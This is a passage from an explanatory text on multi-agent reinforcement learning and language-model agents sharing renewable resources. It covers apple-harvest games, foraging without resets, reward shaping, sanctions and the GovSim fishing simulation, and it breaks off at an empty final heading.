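Here r is the reward just received, o′ is what the agent sees next, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Leaving an apple on the tree brings no immediate reward, but the estimate for leaving it can still rise above the estimate for eating it if good harvests tend to follow. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one, so it keeps learning about the alternatives.

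### When waiting pays

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces a reward t steps away to γ^t of its value. *Why wait?* (2026) notes that γ makes learners impatient by design and that researchers mostly choose its value for computational convenience. In a commons, this choice limits how long an agent will wait for the resource to regrow.

Suppose an agent can eat the last unit of a resource now, or leave it for T steps and then eat two. Waiting is better if 2γ^T is greater than 1, where γ is the agent's discount factor. The agent therefore does better to wait if the delay is at most 6 steps at γ = 0.9, 68 steps at γ = 0.99 or 692 steps at γ = 0.999. An agent with a low enough γ will exhaust a resource even when no other agent is using it.

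Now add rivals, each with a 2% chance per step of taking the unit first. With m rivals, waiting is better only if 2(γ · 0.98^m)^T is greater than 1:

| Rivals | Longest worthwhile wait at γ = 0.99 | Longest worthwhile wait at γ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 68 steps | no limit |
| 1 | 22 steps | 34 steps |
| 11 | 2 steps | 3 steps |

The risk of losing the unit has the same effect as a lower discount factor. With 11 rivals, even an agent that values the future as much as the present should wait only one step longer than an agent with γ = 0.99. If a rival is certain to take one of the two new units, waiting brings one unit later instead of one now, which is never better when γ is below 1.

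### The apple game

Perolat and colleagues brought this problem to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network produces the estimates. They adapted a game from laboratory experiments with people. Agents walk around a grid and earn a reward for each apple they collect. An empty spot regrows its apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares. The last two columns below give the present value of the next apple to an agent that is sure to get it as soon as it appears:

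| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 4 | 0.1 | 10 steps | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0 | never regrows | 0 | 0 |

The agents learned with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so future rewards from a well-stocked patch carried considerable weight. Each agent learned separately, saw only the part of the map in front of it and could not communicate. An episode lasted about 1,000 steps, and the next began with the map full of apples again.

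Agents could also fire a "time-out beam" that removed a rival from the game for 25 steps. The beam did not directly change either agent's reward, but the target could not harvest during those steps and the shooter spent time aiming.

Perolat and colleagues calculate their four measures of a group as follows. Let R_i be the total reward of agent i, N the number of agents, T the length of the episode and t_i the average step at which agent i collected its apples. Averaged over episodes, the measures are:

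efficiency = ΣR_i / T

equality = 1 − Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j| / (2N · ΣR_i)

sustainability = Σt_i / N

peace = (NT − total steps that agents spent in time-out) / T

Efficiency is the group's harvest per step, equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, and peace is the average number of agents not in time-out. If one of twelve agents takes every apple, equality is 0.08. If three of the twelve are in time-out on average, peace is 9.

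The sustainability score measures when agents harvest, not how many apples remain. It is about 500 when agents harvest steadily for 1,000 steps, and about 250 when they harvest steadily but run out of apples at step 500. A group that waited until step 900 and then stripped the map would score above 900.

### Depletion and recovery during training

A single agent on a small map learned to harvest efficiently without exhausting the apples, although a player acting at random on the same map sometimes ate them all. The learning algorithm could therefore produce restraint when no other agent was harvesting.

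Groups on a large open map went through three phases. In the first, which lasted roughly 900 episodes, the agents wandered, collected whatever apples they came across and gradually learned to head for dense patches. They found no use for the beam and stopped firing it. Apples remained plentiful, and efficiency was close to its peak.

Each agent then became better at collecting apples, but together they harvested too quickly. From around episode 900, they stripped the map by about step 500 of an episode, leaving no apples to regrow. At the worst point, they collected fewer than half as many apples per episode as they had at the start of training, when they moved at random.

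Recovery began around episode 1,500, when agents learned to tag rivals when apples were scarce and take the apples those rivals would have eaten. Later they also tagged each other when apples were more abundant. Peace declined, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their levels before the collapse.

The stock recovered mainly because fewer agents were harvesting at any one time. Perolat and colleagues explain that the beam reduced the effective population to a size the apples could support, so the remaining agents could harvest with less risk of depletion. When they disabled the beam, final sustainability was considerably lower. The recovery is therefore weak evidence that the agents learned to restrain themselves.

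It also depended on resets. The agents emptied the map repeatedly over hundreds of episodes, and it was refilled before each new one. Without resets, the first depletion would have ended the experiment long before any agent learned to use the beam.

### Territory and walls

In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could fire the beam. It learned to keep the others out of part of the map, where it maintained a healthy stock of apples and collected more than they did. The other eleven generally depleted the rest of the map. The armed agent's restraint fits the calculation above, since an agent that can keep rivals away is likely to eat whatever regrows.

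When all agents could fire, an agent eventually got more reward by tagging than by not tagging, whatever the others did. The group would have got the most reward with seven agents that never tagged. Competition for apples therefore led to more conflict than was good for the group, even though some conflict protected the stock.

To study the effect of layout, Perolat and colleagues built three maps with identical apples but different walls. Each region had one entrance on the first map and two more on the second, while the third map had no inner walls. Rewards were most unequal on the first map, where the single entrance made it easy to keep others out. The first agent to learn how to guard a region there took a large share of the apples, although the others later caught up. The others never caught up on a fourth map, where one region had denser apples that regrew faster. Being first gave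 no lasting advantage on the maps with several entrances or no inner walls.

Later benchmarks made the game harsher. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), an apple regrows with a probability of 0.025 per step if at least three others are nearby, 0.005 if there are two and 0.001 if there is one. A spot with one apple nearby takes 1,000 steps on average to refill. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the next apple there is worth only 0.09 times as much as one eaten now, even to an agent sure of getting it. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) includes a version with rooms that take two agents to defend, so the defenders must trust each other not to overharvest.

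Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, used these slower regrowth rates to train self-interested learners on three maps:

| Map | Return with individual reward | Return with shared reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open | 67 | 420 |
| Rooms with one entrance | 71 | 338 |
| Rooms with two entrances | 69 | 342 |

Walls made almost no difference to self-interested learners, although the shared-reward results show that every map could support a much larger harvest. This qualifies the earlier finding about private regions, because a defensible room can protect a stock only if some agent learns to defend it and harvest it with restraint. Slower regrowth makes doing so less rewarding. The learning algorithm also differed, and all agents shared one neural network in the main training runs, which probably made it harder for one of them to specialise as an owner.

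Walls limited the damage a single greedy agent could do. Guo and colleagues mixed agents trained on a shared reward, which had learned to leave apples in each patch, with agents trained on their own reward. On the open map, one greedy agent was enough to cause severe losses, because it ate the last apple in patch after patch. On the map with single-entrance rooms, severe losses required more than one greedy agent, because a lone one that had emptied one room still had to find the entrance to the other.

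In the same tests, an agent did better by being restrained than by being greedy only when all the others were restrained. This differs from the 20-agent fishery, where greedy agents always ate more than restrained ones. In the apple game, a group of restrained agents could remain stable if it formed, but self-interested training did not produce one.

Learners can also relieve pressure on a stock without fighting. *In Trust We Survive* (2026) added a trust mechanism to agents that harvested a grid for their own reward. Over 30 runs, these agents had fewer conflicts and left substantially more resources on the map than agents without the mechanism. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) let learners observe an arbitrary environmental signal that they could use to coordinate their harvests. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026)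 varied the map and hid the regrowth rules from language models playing the apple game. Every team eventually exhausted the apples.

### Foraging without a second chance

Resets let agents learn from a collapse that would otherwise kill them. The sustainable foraging problem, devised by Aishwaryaprajna and Lewis, can also be run without resets. In *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for the Sustainable Foraging Problem*, Payne, Aishwaryaprajna and Lewis (2024) tested whether agents could learn restraint within a single lifetime.

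The environment starts with 500 units of resource per agent, and the stock grows by 0.5% every step. An agent starts with 100 units of energy, uses 2 per step and can gather up to 5. A greedy agent gathers every step, while a moderate one gathers only when its energy is below a threshold, such as 50. The reward is the logarithm of the agent's energy, so storing more energy always brings a higher immediate reward.

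At first the stock grows by 2.5 units per agent per step, slightly more than the 2 units an agent needs. A greedy agent on its own takes 5 units per step and empties the stock in about 139 steps. It then has about 500 units of energy, enough for roughly 250 more steps. If it switches to moderate gathering by about step 100, it can recover by living on its reserves while the stock regrows.

Payne and colleagues compared two ways of learning. In online neuroevolution, each agent has 30 small networks and, after every step, replaces the worst with a mutated combination of two better ones. Selection acts among the networks within each agent, and agents inherit nothing from one another. The second method adjusts a single network by Q-learning. They call it a deep recurrent Q-network, although its basic version, like the evolved networks, has no memory.

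These basic networks receive the current stock as an input but cannot tell whether it is rising or falling. In a second set of experiments, the researchers added long short-term memory (LSTM), a network layer that can retain information over time, and gave the agents their last 25 observations. Agents in these experiments could also choose between several thresholds. Each result comes from 30 runs:

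| Learner | One agent | Ten agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuroevolution, no memory | quickly turns greedy, and most starve | quickly turn greedy, and all die |
| Q-learning, no memory | turns greedy more slowly; 16% survive 1,000 steps with two actions | most turn greedy, and all die |
| Neuroevolution with memory | greedy at first, then often cuts back in time | cut back too late; agents last 3,000 steps in 14% of runs |
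| Q-learning with memory | moderate in most runs | most die |

Among solitary Q-learners without memory, the 16% that survived did so because they failed to learn the greedy strategy, so survival alone does not show that an agent has learned restraint. The survival rates are also hard to compare directly because the ten-agent tests with memory ran for 3,000 steps and the single-agent tests ran for 1,000.

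Memory clearly helped solitary agents notice the decline in time, but it did not rescue the groups. Ten greedy agents empty their stock of 5,000 units in about 139 steps, the same time a single greedy agent takes to empty 500. If one of the ten gathers only the 2 units it needs, the stock lasts until about step 152. The moderate agent then has about 50 units of energy and starves some 25 steps later, while its greedy neighbours each have over 500 and live for more than 250 steps. An agent that foresees the collapse but cannot stop the others therefore does better to build up reserves beforehand.

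The ten-agent results may also reflect a learning problem. A solitary agent that cuts its harvest can soon observe a slower decline in the resource. In a group of ten, the same change has a tenth of the effect, and the other nine agents are changing their behaviour at the same time. The experiment does not separate this difficulty from the lack of a reward for restraint.

### Patience, group size and scarcity

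*The evolution of forecasting for decision making in dynamic environments* (2021) models a population in which some agents predict how the environment will change. Short-sighted agents make the resource fluctuate, which reduces average profit below what an ordinary tragedy of the commons would leave. Forecasting can prevent this additional loss, but it does not solve the tragedy itself.

Patient agents can sustain cooperation if acting greedily is likely enough to harm their own future. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions for this in groups of k reinforcement learners. Each member can contribute an amount c to a common pot. The contributions are multiplied by r_A in a healthy environment or by a smaller number r_B in a degraded one, and all members share the result equally. Each member that contributes nothing raises the risk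 of degradation by 1/k, and a degraded environment recovers only if everyone contributes.

In a healthy environment where everyone else contributes, an agent gains c(1 − r_A/k) by holding back once. The expected cost in the next round is γc(r_A − r_B)/k. Full cooperation is therefore stable only if

k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

provided that γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1, so that members also contribute when the environment is degraded. With r_A = 4 and r_B = 1.5, learners with γ = 0.5 can sustain cooperation in groups of five, and learners with γ = 0.99 in groups of six. No amount of patience is enough for a group of seven, because each agent's effect on the environment is too small. These agents contribute to a shared good rather than harvest one, but the dilution of responsibility is the same as among the ten foragers. Universal defection may be stable too, so even in a small enough group the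 condition does not guarantee that learners will end up cooperating.

The effect of scarcity on restraint depends on how severe the scarcity is. In *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020) trained four controllers that drew water from one tank by opening valves. Connected controllers also added a tenth of their neighbours' rewards to their own. The tank started with 0.5 units, each open valve removed 0.025 per step, and an episode ended when the tank was empty or after 1,000 steps. Unlike fish or apples, the water returned at a constant rate, however little was left.

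As Pretorius and colleagues lowered the inflow from 0.1 to 0.042 per step, the controllers kept their valves closed more of the time. When the inflow fell to 0.03, three of the seven learning algorithms showed much less restraint, although they needed more. The researchers attribute this to short-sighted behaviour under extreme scarcity. The way agents explore may also contribute, because valves that are open half the time at random empty the tank in about 62 steps at an inflow of 0.042, but in 25 steps at 0.03. Untrained controllers at the lower inflow therefore have little chance to experience the long-term benefits of restraint.

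Whether learners look after a resource also depends on what else they can eat. Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (*Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents*, 2026) trained agents for a million episodes, each with 1,024 steps and 40 seasonal cycles. The most nutritious plant was rare and easily overharvested, and a useless weed crowded it out. Another edible plant grew wild but brought little reward.

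Small groups of agents learned to water the nutritious plant and remove the weed around it, but only when wild food was scarce and the discount factor γ was high (0.999 in the successful example). When wild food was abundant, agents with the same γ kept foraging. When wild food was scarce but γ was lower, they searched for the little there was and never learned to cultivate.

In larger groups, cheaters harvested plants that others had tended, and cultivation became unstable. It became stable again when the researchers added social learning, which let successful practices pass from one generation to the next.

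## Changing what agents are rewarded for

A learner that is rewarded only for the apples it collects gains nothing by sparing apples for its neighbours. An experimenter can change only the reward, keeping the map, the apples and the learning algorithm the same, and see whether the stock lasts longer. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) does this with Harvest, a version of the apple game for five agents. An empty spot regrows its apple with a probability per step of 0.05 if at least three other apples are close by, 0.02 if there are two, 0.005 if there is one and 0 if there are none. Agents can fine each other with a beam, which takes 1 unit of reward from the user and 50 from the target.

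### Envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues borrowed a model of fairness from behavioural economics. In each step, agent i receives

u_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

Here r_i is the reward from the game, N is the number of agents, and the sums run over all the other agents j. The quantity e is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older rewards count for less. A running total is necessary because two agents rarely eat at the same moment. The weight α sets how much an agent dislikes having less than others, and β sets how much it dislikes having more. The paper compares these dislikes to envy and guilt, respectively. Its best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

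Suppose that an envious agent and three of its neighbours each have a running total of 10, while a fifth, greedy agent has 30. The envious agent loses 5/4 × 20 = 25 units per step. If it fines the greedy agent, its own total drops to 9 and the greedy agent's to −20, and its loss shrinks to about 4 units per step. The fine is therefore well worth the 1 unit that the envious agent gives up.

In Harvest, envy helped far more than guilt, the aversion to being ahead. One envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it fined those that took too much. Giving all five agents guilt brought only a small improvement. Guilt helped more than envy in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. Agents with guilt quickly learn to clean, since cleaning gives the others more apples. In Harvest, guilt is a noisy signal because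 whether an apple is safe to take depends on the constantly changing arrangement of apples. Fines, by contrast, come just when an agent overharvests. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy signal, effective policing did not develop.

The fines wiped out a large share of the group's gains. Each fine destroyed 51 units of reward, equal to the reward from 51 apples.

The penalties also depend only on how agents compare with each other, not on how the catch compares with regrowth, so both are zero if all five agents strip the map at the same speed. Success in Harvest depends on some agents getting ahead early enough to be fined. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that inequity-averse agents did not learn to cooperate in a ten-agent version of the game, though they might have needed longer training.

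Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, used a reward without this gap. Their agents maximise

u = (Σ w_j · R_j^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where R_j is the future return of agent j and w_j is the weight it receives. At ρ = 1 this is a weighted average, and lower values of ρ give more importance to whoever has least. For two agents with equal weights, returns of 100 and 20 are worth 60 at ρ = 1 but only 33 at ρ = −1, where an even split of 50 and 50 is worth more. Because u falls when everyone's future harvest falls, an agent loses by joining in a general depletion even if all suffer equally. In both Harvest and Cleanup, groups trained this way collected more, and shared it more equally, than selfish or inequity-averse agents.

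In *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), agents that placed more value on others' rewards were more likely to leave a patch before exhausting it, and they stayed slightly further from the rest of the group.

### Letting evolution choose the reward

In all these experiments, the researchers designed the motive by hand, whereas Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) evolved one in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. They kept a population of 50 agents and repeatedly drew five to play a 1,000-step episode.

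Each agent has a policy network, which chooses its actions, and uses a reward network, which adds an internal reward to the apples:

total reward = reward from the game + v · max(0, Wf + b)

The list f contains one number for each of the five players, describing how well that player is doing. W, b and v are the 14 weights of a network with two hidden units. In the inner loop, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy network to raise the total reward. In the much slower outer loop, evolution copies and mutates the reward networks. Fitness is apples minus fines and excludes the internal reward, so a reward network cannot spread just by giving its agent a high internal reward.

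Wang and colleagues varied three parts of this design, including how they matched agents. Under random matching, any five agents could meet. Under assortative matching, the experimenters ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank. In Harvest, an agent counted as cooperative if it had collected less than its group's average.

They also varied whether agents shared a reward network. In the individual version, each agent had its own, which evolution selected by that agent's return. In the shared version, reward networks formed a separate population. All five players in an episode used the same one, and evolution selected it by the group's total return. Evolution still selected the policy networks by individual return.

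The last difference was in f. The backward-looking version used each player's recent rewards, with 2.5% of the running total fading per step. The forward-looking version used each player's own estimate of its future rewards. With backward-looking inputs, the results in Harvest were:

| Reward network | Matching | Group's total reward per episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | random | about 400 |
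| None | assortative | about 400 |
| Individual | random | moderately higher |
| Individual | assortative | very high |
| Shared | random | about as high as with assortative matching |

A group gets a total of 400, or 80 per agent, if everyone collects as fast as possible. The best versions matched the hand-designed inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues. Forward-looking inputs gave lower and less stable results, probably because they are useless until agents have learned to predict their rewards well. Agents with these inputs also fined each other more.

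Assortative matching achieved nothing by itself because every learner still tried to maximise its own apples, whoever it played with. An individual reward network under random matching did little because evolution tended to make it selfish. A simple example shows why. Suppose that a restrained agent gives up 20 apples, and that the patches it spares produce 60 more, which the five players share equally:

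| Restrained agents among the other four | A restrained agent collects | A greedy agent collects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 72 | 80 |
| 2 | 96 | 104 |
| 4 | 120 | 128 |

A group of five restrained agents collects 600 apples, and a group of five greedy agents collects 400. But under random matching, both kinds meet the same mix of partners on average, so the greedy kind is always 8 apples ahead and its reward network gets copied. If restrained agents meet only each other, they collect 120 apples each, against 80 in the greedy groups, and restraint spreads. Restraint also spreads if all the players in an episode share one reward network. They then have the same motives, so a restrained network never competes with a greedy one inside a group, and selection depends only on the group totals. This is multilevel selection with only the between-group part, at least as far as motives are concerned.

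The success of the shared network therefore depends on a rule that the experimenters enforce. Assortative matching also needs outside help, in the form of an accurate record of what each agent collected. The measure used in Harvest cannot distinguish a restrained agent from a clumsy one. As in the earlier apple game, the map refills after every episode.

### How much reward agents must share

A designer may not need to make agents care about the group as much as about themselves. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let each agent keep a fraction s of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others:

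R′_i = s · R_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σ R_j

They look for the largest s at which agents trained to be selfish switch to cooperation. At s = 1/n, every agent maximises the group's total. Without reward sharing, groups of two to four in their apple game kept the stock in good condition in all five training runs, but groups of five to seven depleted it because each agent bore too little of the damage it caused.

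In the example above, an agent that holds back gets 8 fewer apples, and each of the others gets 12 more. With sharing, holding back changes the agent's reward by −8s + 12(1 − s), which is positive if s is below 0.6. At s = 0.5, a learner in an otherwise restrained group gets a reward of 120 by holding back and 118 by being greedy, so it learns restraint.

Selection within that group could still favour greed. The greedy agent gets 118, which is less than it could have had, but its restrained neighbours get only 110.5 each. If these five agents are the whole population and the most successful one is copied, greed spreads. To remove the greedy agent's lead, s would have to fall to 1/5. A reward strong enough to teach restraint may therefore be too weak to stop selection from favouring greed.

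### A planner that allocates resources

A designer can also change what agents receive without changing their motives. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) simulated a network of 50 agents with an average of four neighbours each. Every agent is the centre of a local pool that it shares with its neighbours. Contributors put part of their resources into every pool they belong to, while defectors put in nothing. Each pool grows by 50%, up to a limit that depends on how many members contributed, and a planner divides it among the members. Half the agents start as defectors, and all agents tend to copy neighbours with higher payoffs, so selection continues throughout.

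An agent with four neighbours and 20 units contributes 12.5 units, which grow to 18.75. If each pool is divided equally, the contributor gets back only a fifth of this, 3.75 units. It loses 8.75 units by contributing, and defection spreads. If members receive shares in proportion to what they put in, the contributor gets back all 18.75 units and a defector gets nothing. But agents also use up resources every round, and one with four neighbours cannot contribute if it has fewer than 5 units. A defector that starts with 20 units has fewer than 5 after four rounds and can never contribute again.

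Oin and colleagues then trained a neural network to act as the planner. Its reward was the average amount of resources that agents held in the next round, with no bonus for cooperation or equality. On networks with a few highly connected agents, it did much better than the two simple rules:

| Allocation | Final share of contributors | Resources held by agents | Gini coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
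| Equal | near 0 | near 0 | near 0, as all are equally poor |
| Proportional | about 0.5 | rise, then decline | about 0.65 |
| Learned planner | nearly 1 | higher than under either simple rule | about 0.3 |

On regular networks, where each agent has four neighbours, full cooperation would let each agent hold about 443 units. In roughly two thirds of the local groups sampled from the planner's runs, the average holding was above 430.

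The planner mostly rewarded contributions but gave more protection to the poor. On regular networks, its decisions in the poorest groups resembled allocating 55% of the pool proportionally, 40% equally, and the rest to the agent at the centre. In slightly richer groups, the proportional share rose to 95%. Where some agents had many more neighbours than others, the planner also shared more equally around the best-connected agents when their groups were rich.

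Without examples from hand-written rules, none of the planner's eight training runs reached 90% cooperation. Seven of eight did when it could imitate three such rules, one of which already mixed equal and proportional allocation according to the state of the pool. The planner's results in the table come from runs of only 200 rounds, but over 20,000 rounds on new networks, its performance declined on two of the four network types. A simpler rule based on local resources and number of neighbours, which the researchers extracted from the planner's behaviour, kept cooperation high on all four.

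The study shows that a designer can sustain cooperation while selfish strategies remain in competition. However, its agents fill the pools with their own contributions and can take from them only through the planner. Fishing fleets and agents foraging for apples on a map take the resource directly, so a planner would first need control over what they harvest.

### When selfish agents enter

If a designer sets every agent's reward, there is no selfish motive that can spread. Adding agents that the designer did not train is a harder test. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are easy to exploit, and Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) argue in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* that selfish learners can free-ride on any society trained on a collective reward. The mixed groups of Guo and colleagues support this argument for the apple game, since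 one greedy agent did severe damage on an open map.

*Melting Pot*, the collection of games introduced earlier, includes tests of this kind. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, two greedy agents join fourteen residents, or six join ten. Residents can succeed only if they harvest sustainably and drive the intruders away from the patches. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a smaller test with two exploiters and five copies of the agent under evaluation. Agents trained by advantage alignment, a method that takes into account how an agent's actions affect other learners, did better than agents trained on the group's summed reward and kept two apple bushes alive for longer. The researchers tested the best of ten training runs, so the result is evidence of what the method can achieve, not of its typical performance.

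The number of intruders is fixed in these tests, but selection would let them multiply. In the example with 80 to 128 apples, suppose one agent in a restrained population of 50 acquires its own greedy reward network. If groups form at random and agents reproduce in proportion to their harvest, greedy agents become the majority after about 56 generations. The shared reward network cannot prevent this because the greedy agents no longer use it.

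### Sanctions, matching and control of entry

Sanctions have the best experimental support in Harvest. Hughes and colleagues made one agent in five envious and left the other four as ordinary selfish learners, and the envious agent's fines still restrained them. But the enforcer loses reward each time it fines another agent, while everyone benefits from the apples it saves. Agents that harvest with restraint and leave the fining to others therefore do better than the enforcer, a problem biologists and economists call second-order free-riding.

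Dong and colleagues calculated the effect in a simple public goods game. A punisher loses 0.35 units for each defector it punishes, so in a group with two defectors it earns 0.70 less than an agent that contributes but doesn't punish. Punishers disappeared, and cooperation then failed from every starting mixture. Cooperation could last if punishers also punished contributors who didn't punish, or if agents that behaved alike in the game tended to adopt the same habits of reward and punishment. With this tendency built into their training, agents learned stable cooperation in the ten-agent version of Harvest. However, an entrant trained without it could again leave the punishing to others.

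Eccles and colleagues tried reciprocity instead. They trained one selfish learner together with four imitators, which lose reward when their treatment of others differs from the selfish learner's:

internal reward = −(imitator's score − selfish learner's score)²

In one version for Harvest, the score is higher for taking apples that have many others nearby. If the selfish learner strips sparse patches, the imitators soon do the same, and the selfish learner loses future apples. Groups with imitators first depleted the map, then recovered as training continued. In a group of purely selfish agents, the average apple was eaten 10% of the way through the episode, compared with 50% for perfectly steady harvesting. The groups with imitators harvested more sustainably, although they still came close to exhausting the apples.

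This works only on an entrant that learns from the imitators' response. If the entrant is a fixed greedy program, the imitators' reward pushes them to copy its greed. The entrant's restraint may also disappear once the imitators are gone. When Eccles and colleagues took a selfish learner that had become cooperative in Cleanup and let it continue learning among copies of itself, cooperation quickly declined.

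Matching rules leave greedy agents to deplete their own patches, so other agents don't have to give up reward to punish them. The assortative matching of Wang and colleagues would do this to a greedy entrant as soon as it had a record of taking too much. But a newcomer has no record, so it can strip a patch in its first episode. Matching also can't separate greedy agents from the rest if all agents draw on one fishery or reservoir, because there is no other stock to send them to.

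The most direct answer is to control entry. A shared reward network already depends on this, because every player in an episode must use the same network. The contract to exchange rewards that Willis and colleagues describe also requires agents to commit in advance. In the example, an entrant that refuses to share keeps all 128 of its apples, more than the 120 it would get by joining and holding back. A gatekeeper would have to verify an agent's motives or limit how much it can take. Limiting the harvest is probably easier, because the gatekeeper can count apples without knowing the agent's motives.

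## Language-model agents sharing a renewable resource

The reinforcement learners in the apple game started with random moves and learned about depletion by causing it. A language model reads the rules before its first harvest, and its training on human writing already influences that first choice. The experiments below involve no selection, so they show how these models treat a shared resource before variants start to compete.

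### GovSim

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation that several later studies extend, in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents running the same language model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month for 12 months, every agent privately chooses a catch. The agents then see what the others took and discuss it freely, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton cap. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and does not recover for the rest of the run. In two other versions with the same arithmetic, the agents are shepherds on a pasture or factory owners who pollute a river. The instructions explain the rules without encouraging cooperation or greed.

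If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 tons remain and double to 100, and the group can repeat this every month. If each catches 12, only 40 remain and grow back to 80. The next month's catch leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents try to catch 60 tons, but the lake holds only 40. Each agent ends up with 32 tons instead of the 120 it could have caught in a year at 10 tons a month.

A selfish agent has some reason to hold back only if it looks several months ahead. While the lake is below its cap, a ton of fish left in the water becomes two tons next month. If five agents share those equally, the one that left the ton gets back only 0.4 tons. If everyone leaves the fish alone for three months, the ton becomes eight, and a fifth of that is 1.6 tons. Restraint therefore benefits an agent that can work this out, cares about later months and expects the others to hold back too. A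 group can collapse because any of these conditions is missing, and an observer who sees only the collapse can't tell which one it was.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models available in 2024, running each five times in each of the three versions, and most failed to keep the resource going for all 12 months. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 of its 15 runs (53.3%). Claude-3 Opus succeeded in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. The other eight models in the main comparison never succeeded. Seven of those eight harvested only 20 to 21 units per agent in an entire run. Five agents taking 20 units each would use up the whole stock, so these models must have emptied it in the first month of nearly every run, before the agents could talk.

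Discussion helped the models that survived long enough to use it. When Piatti and colleagues removed it for the four best models, overuse rose by 22%. With discussion, the agents mostly agreed on limits at or below what the resource could replace. But these agreements were fragile. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In some runs the original agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less, and in others the resource collapsed.

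Piatti and colleagues suspected that the models could not foresee the consequences of their harvests, so they gave each model separate reasoning problems. Models that more often chose a sustainable harvest when tested alone also made the resource last longer in the simulation (R² = 0.92), although none chose a sustainable harvest more than about 30% of the time. This is consistent with poor forecasting, but more capable models tend to do better on all such tests. Skill at estimating what other agents would do was also closely related to how long the resource lasted (R² = 0.82), so the correlations do not establish a single cause.

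### "What if everybody does that?"

In moral philosophy, universalization means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did the same. Piatti and colleagues applied this idea by adding a statement to each agent's memory that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a specified amount. Groups then lasted four months longer on average, and their total gain rose by 29 units.

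The sentence combines a moral appeal with the answer to the arithmetic problem. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing version with three runs per model and added new models. GPT-4o survived the full year even without the sentence, but it fished too cautiously and caught 71 tons per agent. With the sentence it caught 116, close to the maximum of 120. This suggests that the arithmetic answer matters more, since an appeal to think of others would be unlikely to make a restrained agent take more, whereas knowing the limit would.

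Curvo and colleagues also turned the problem around. In their "trash" version, housemates have to remove rubbish that keeps piling up, and the house becomes unlivable if they remove too little. They describe it as mathematically equivalent to the fishery. The table shows the average number of months survived, out of 12:

| Model | Fishing | Fishing with the added sentence | Trash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
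| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7.7 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 | 12 |

Curvo and colleagues relate the difference to loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to obtain an equal gain. The agents also discussed taking turns with the rubbish but never with the fishing. A simpler possibility is that the model does as much as it can of whatever job it is given, which would empty a lake but keep a house clean. If so, its success with the rubbish would not be evidence of restraint.

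The replication also tested groups that mixed models. In groups of one GPT-4o-mini agent and four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the GPT-4o-mini agent overfished in the first month, then agreed to cut its catch, and all the groups lasted the year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents among the five, one run in three lasted. With three, the fish stock collapsed in the first month.

When GPT-4o-mini joined four GPT-4-turbo agents instead, the groups lasted only 3.7 months on average, although GPT-4-turbo on its own had a perfect record. One possible reason is that a fixed catch of 10 tons each sustains the lake only when it is full. If one agent takes 20 tons in the first month and the others take 10 each, the lake grows back to only 80. Taking 10 tons each from then on reduces the stock to 60, then to 20, and exhausts it in the fourth month. The agents have to drop to 8 tons each to hold the stock at 80, or to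 6 to restore it in one month. DeepSeek-V3 did cut its catch below the usual level when necessary.

### Results with the models of 2026

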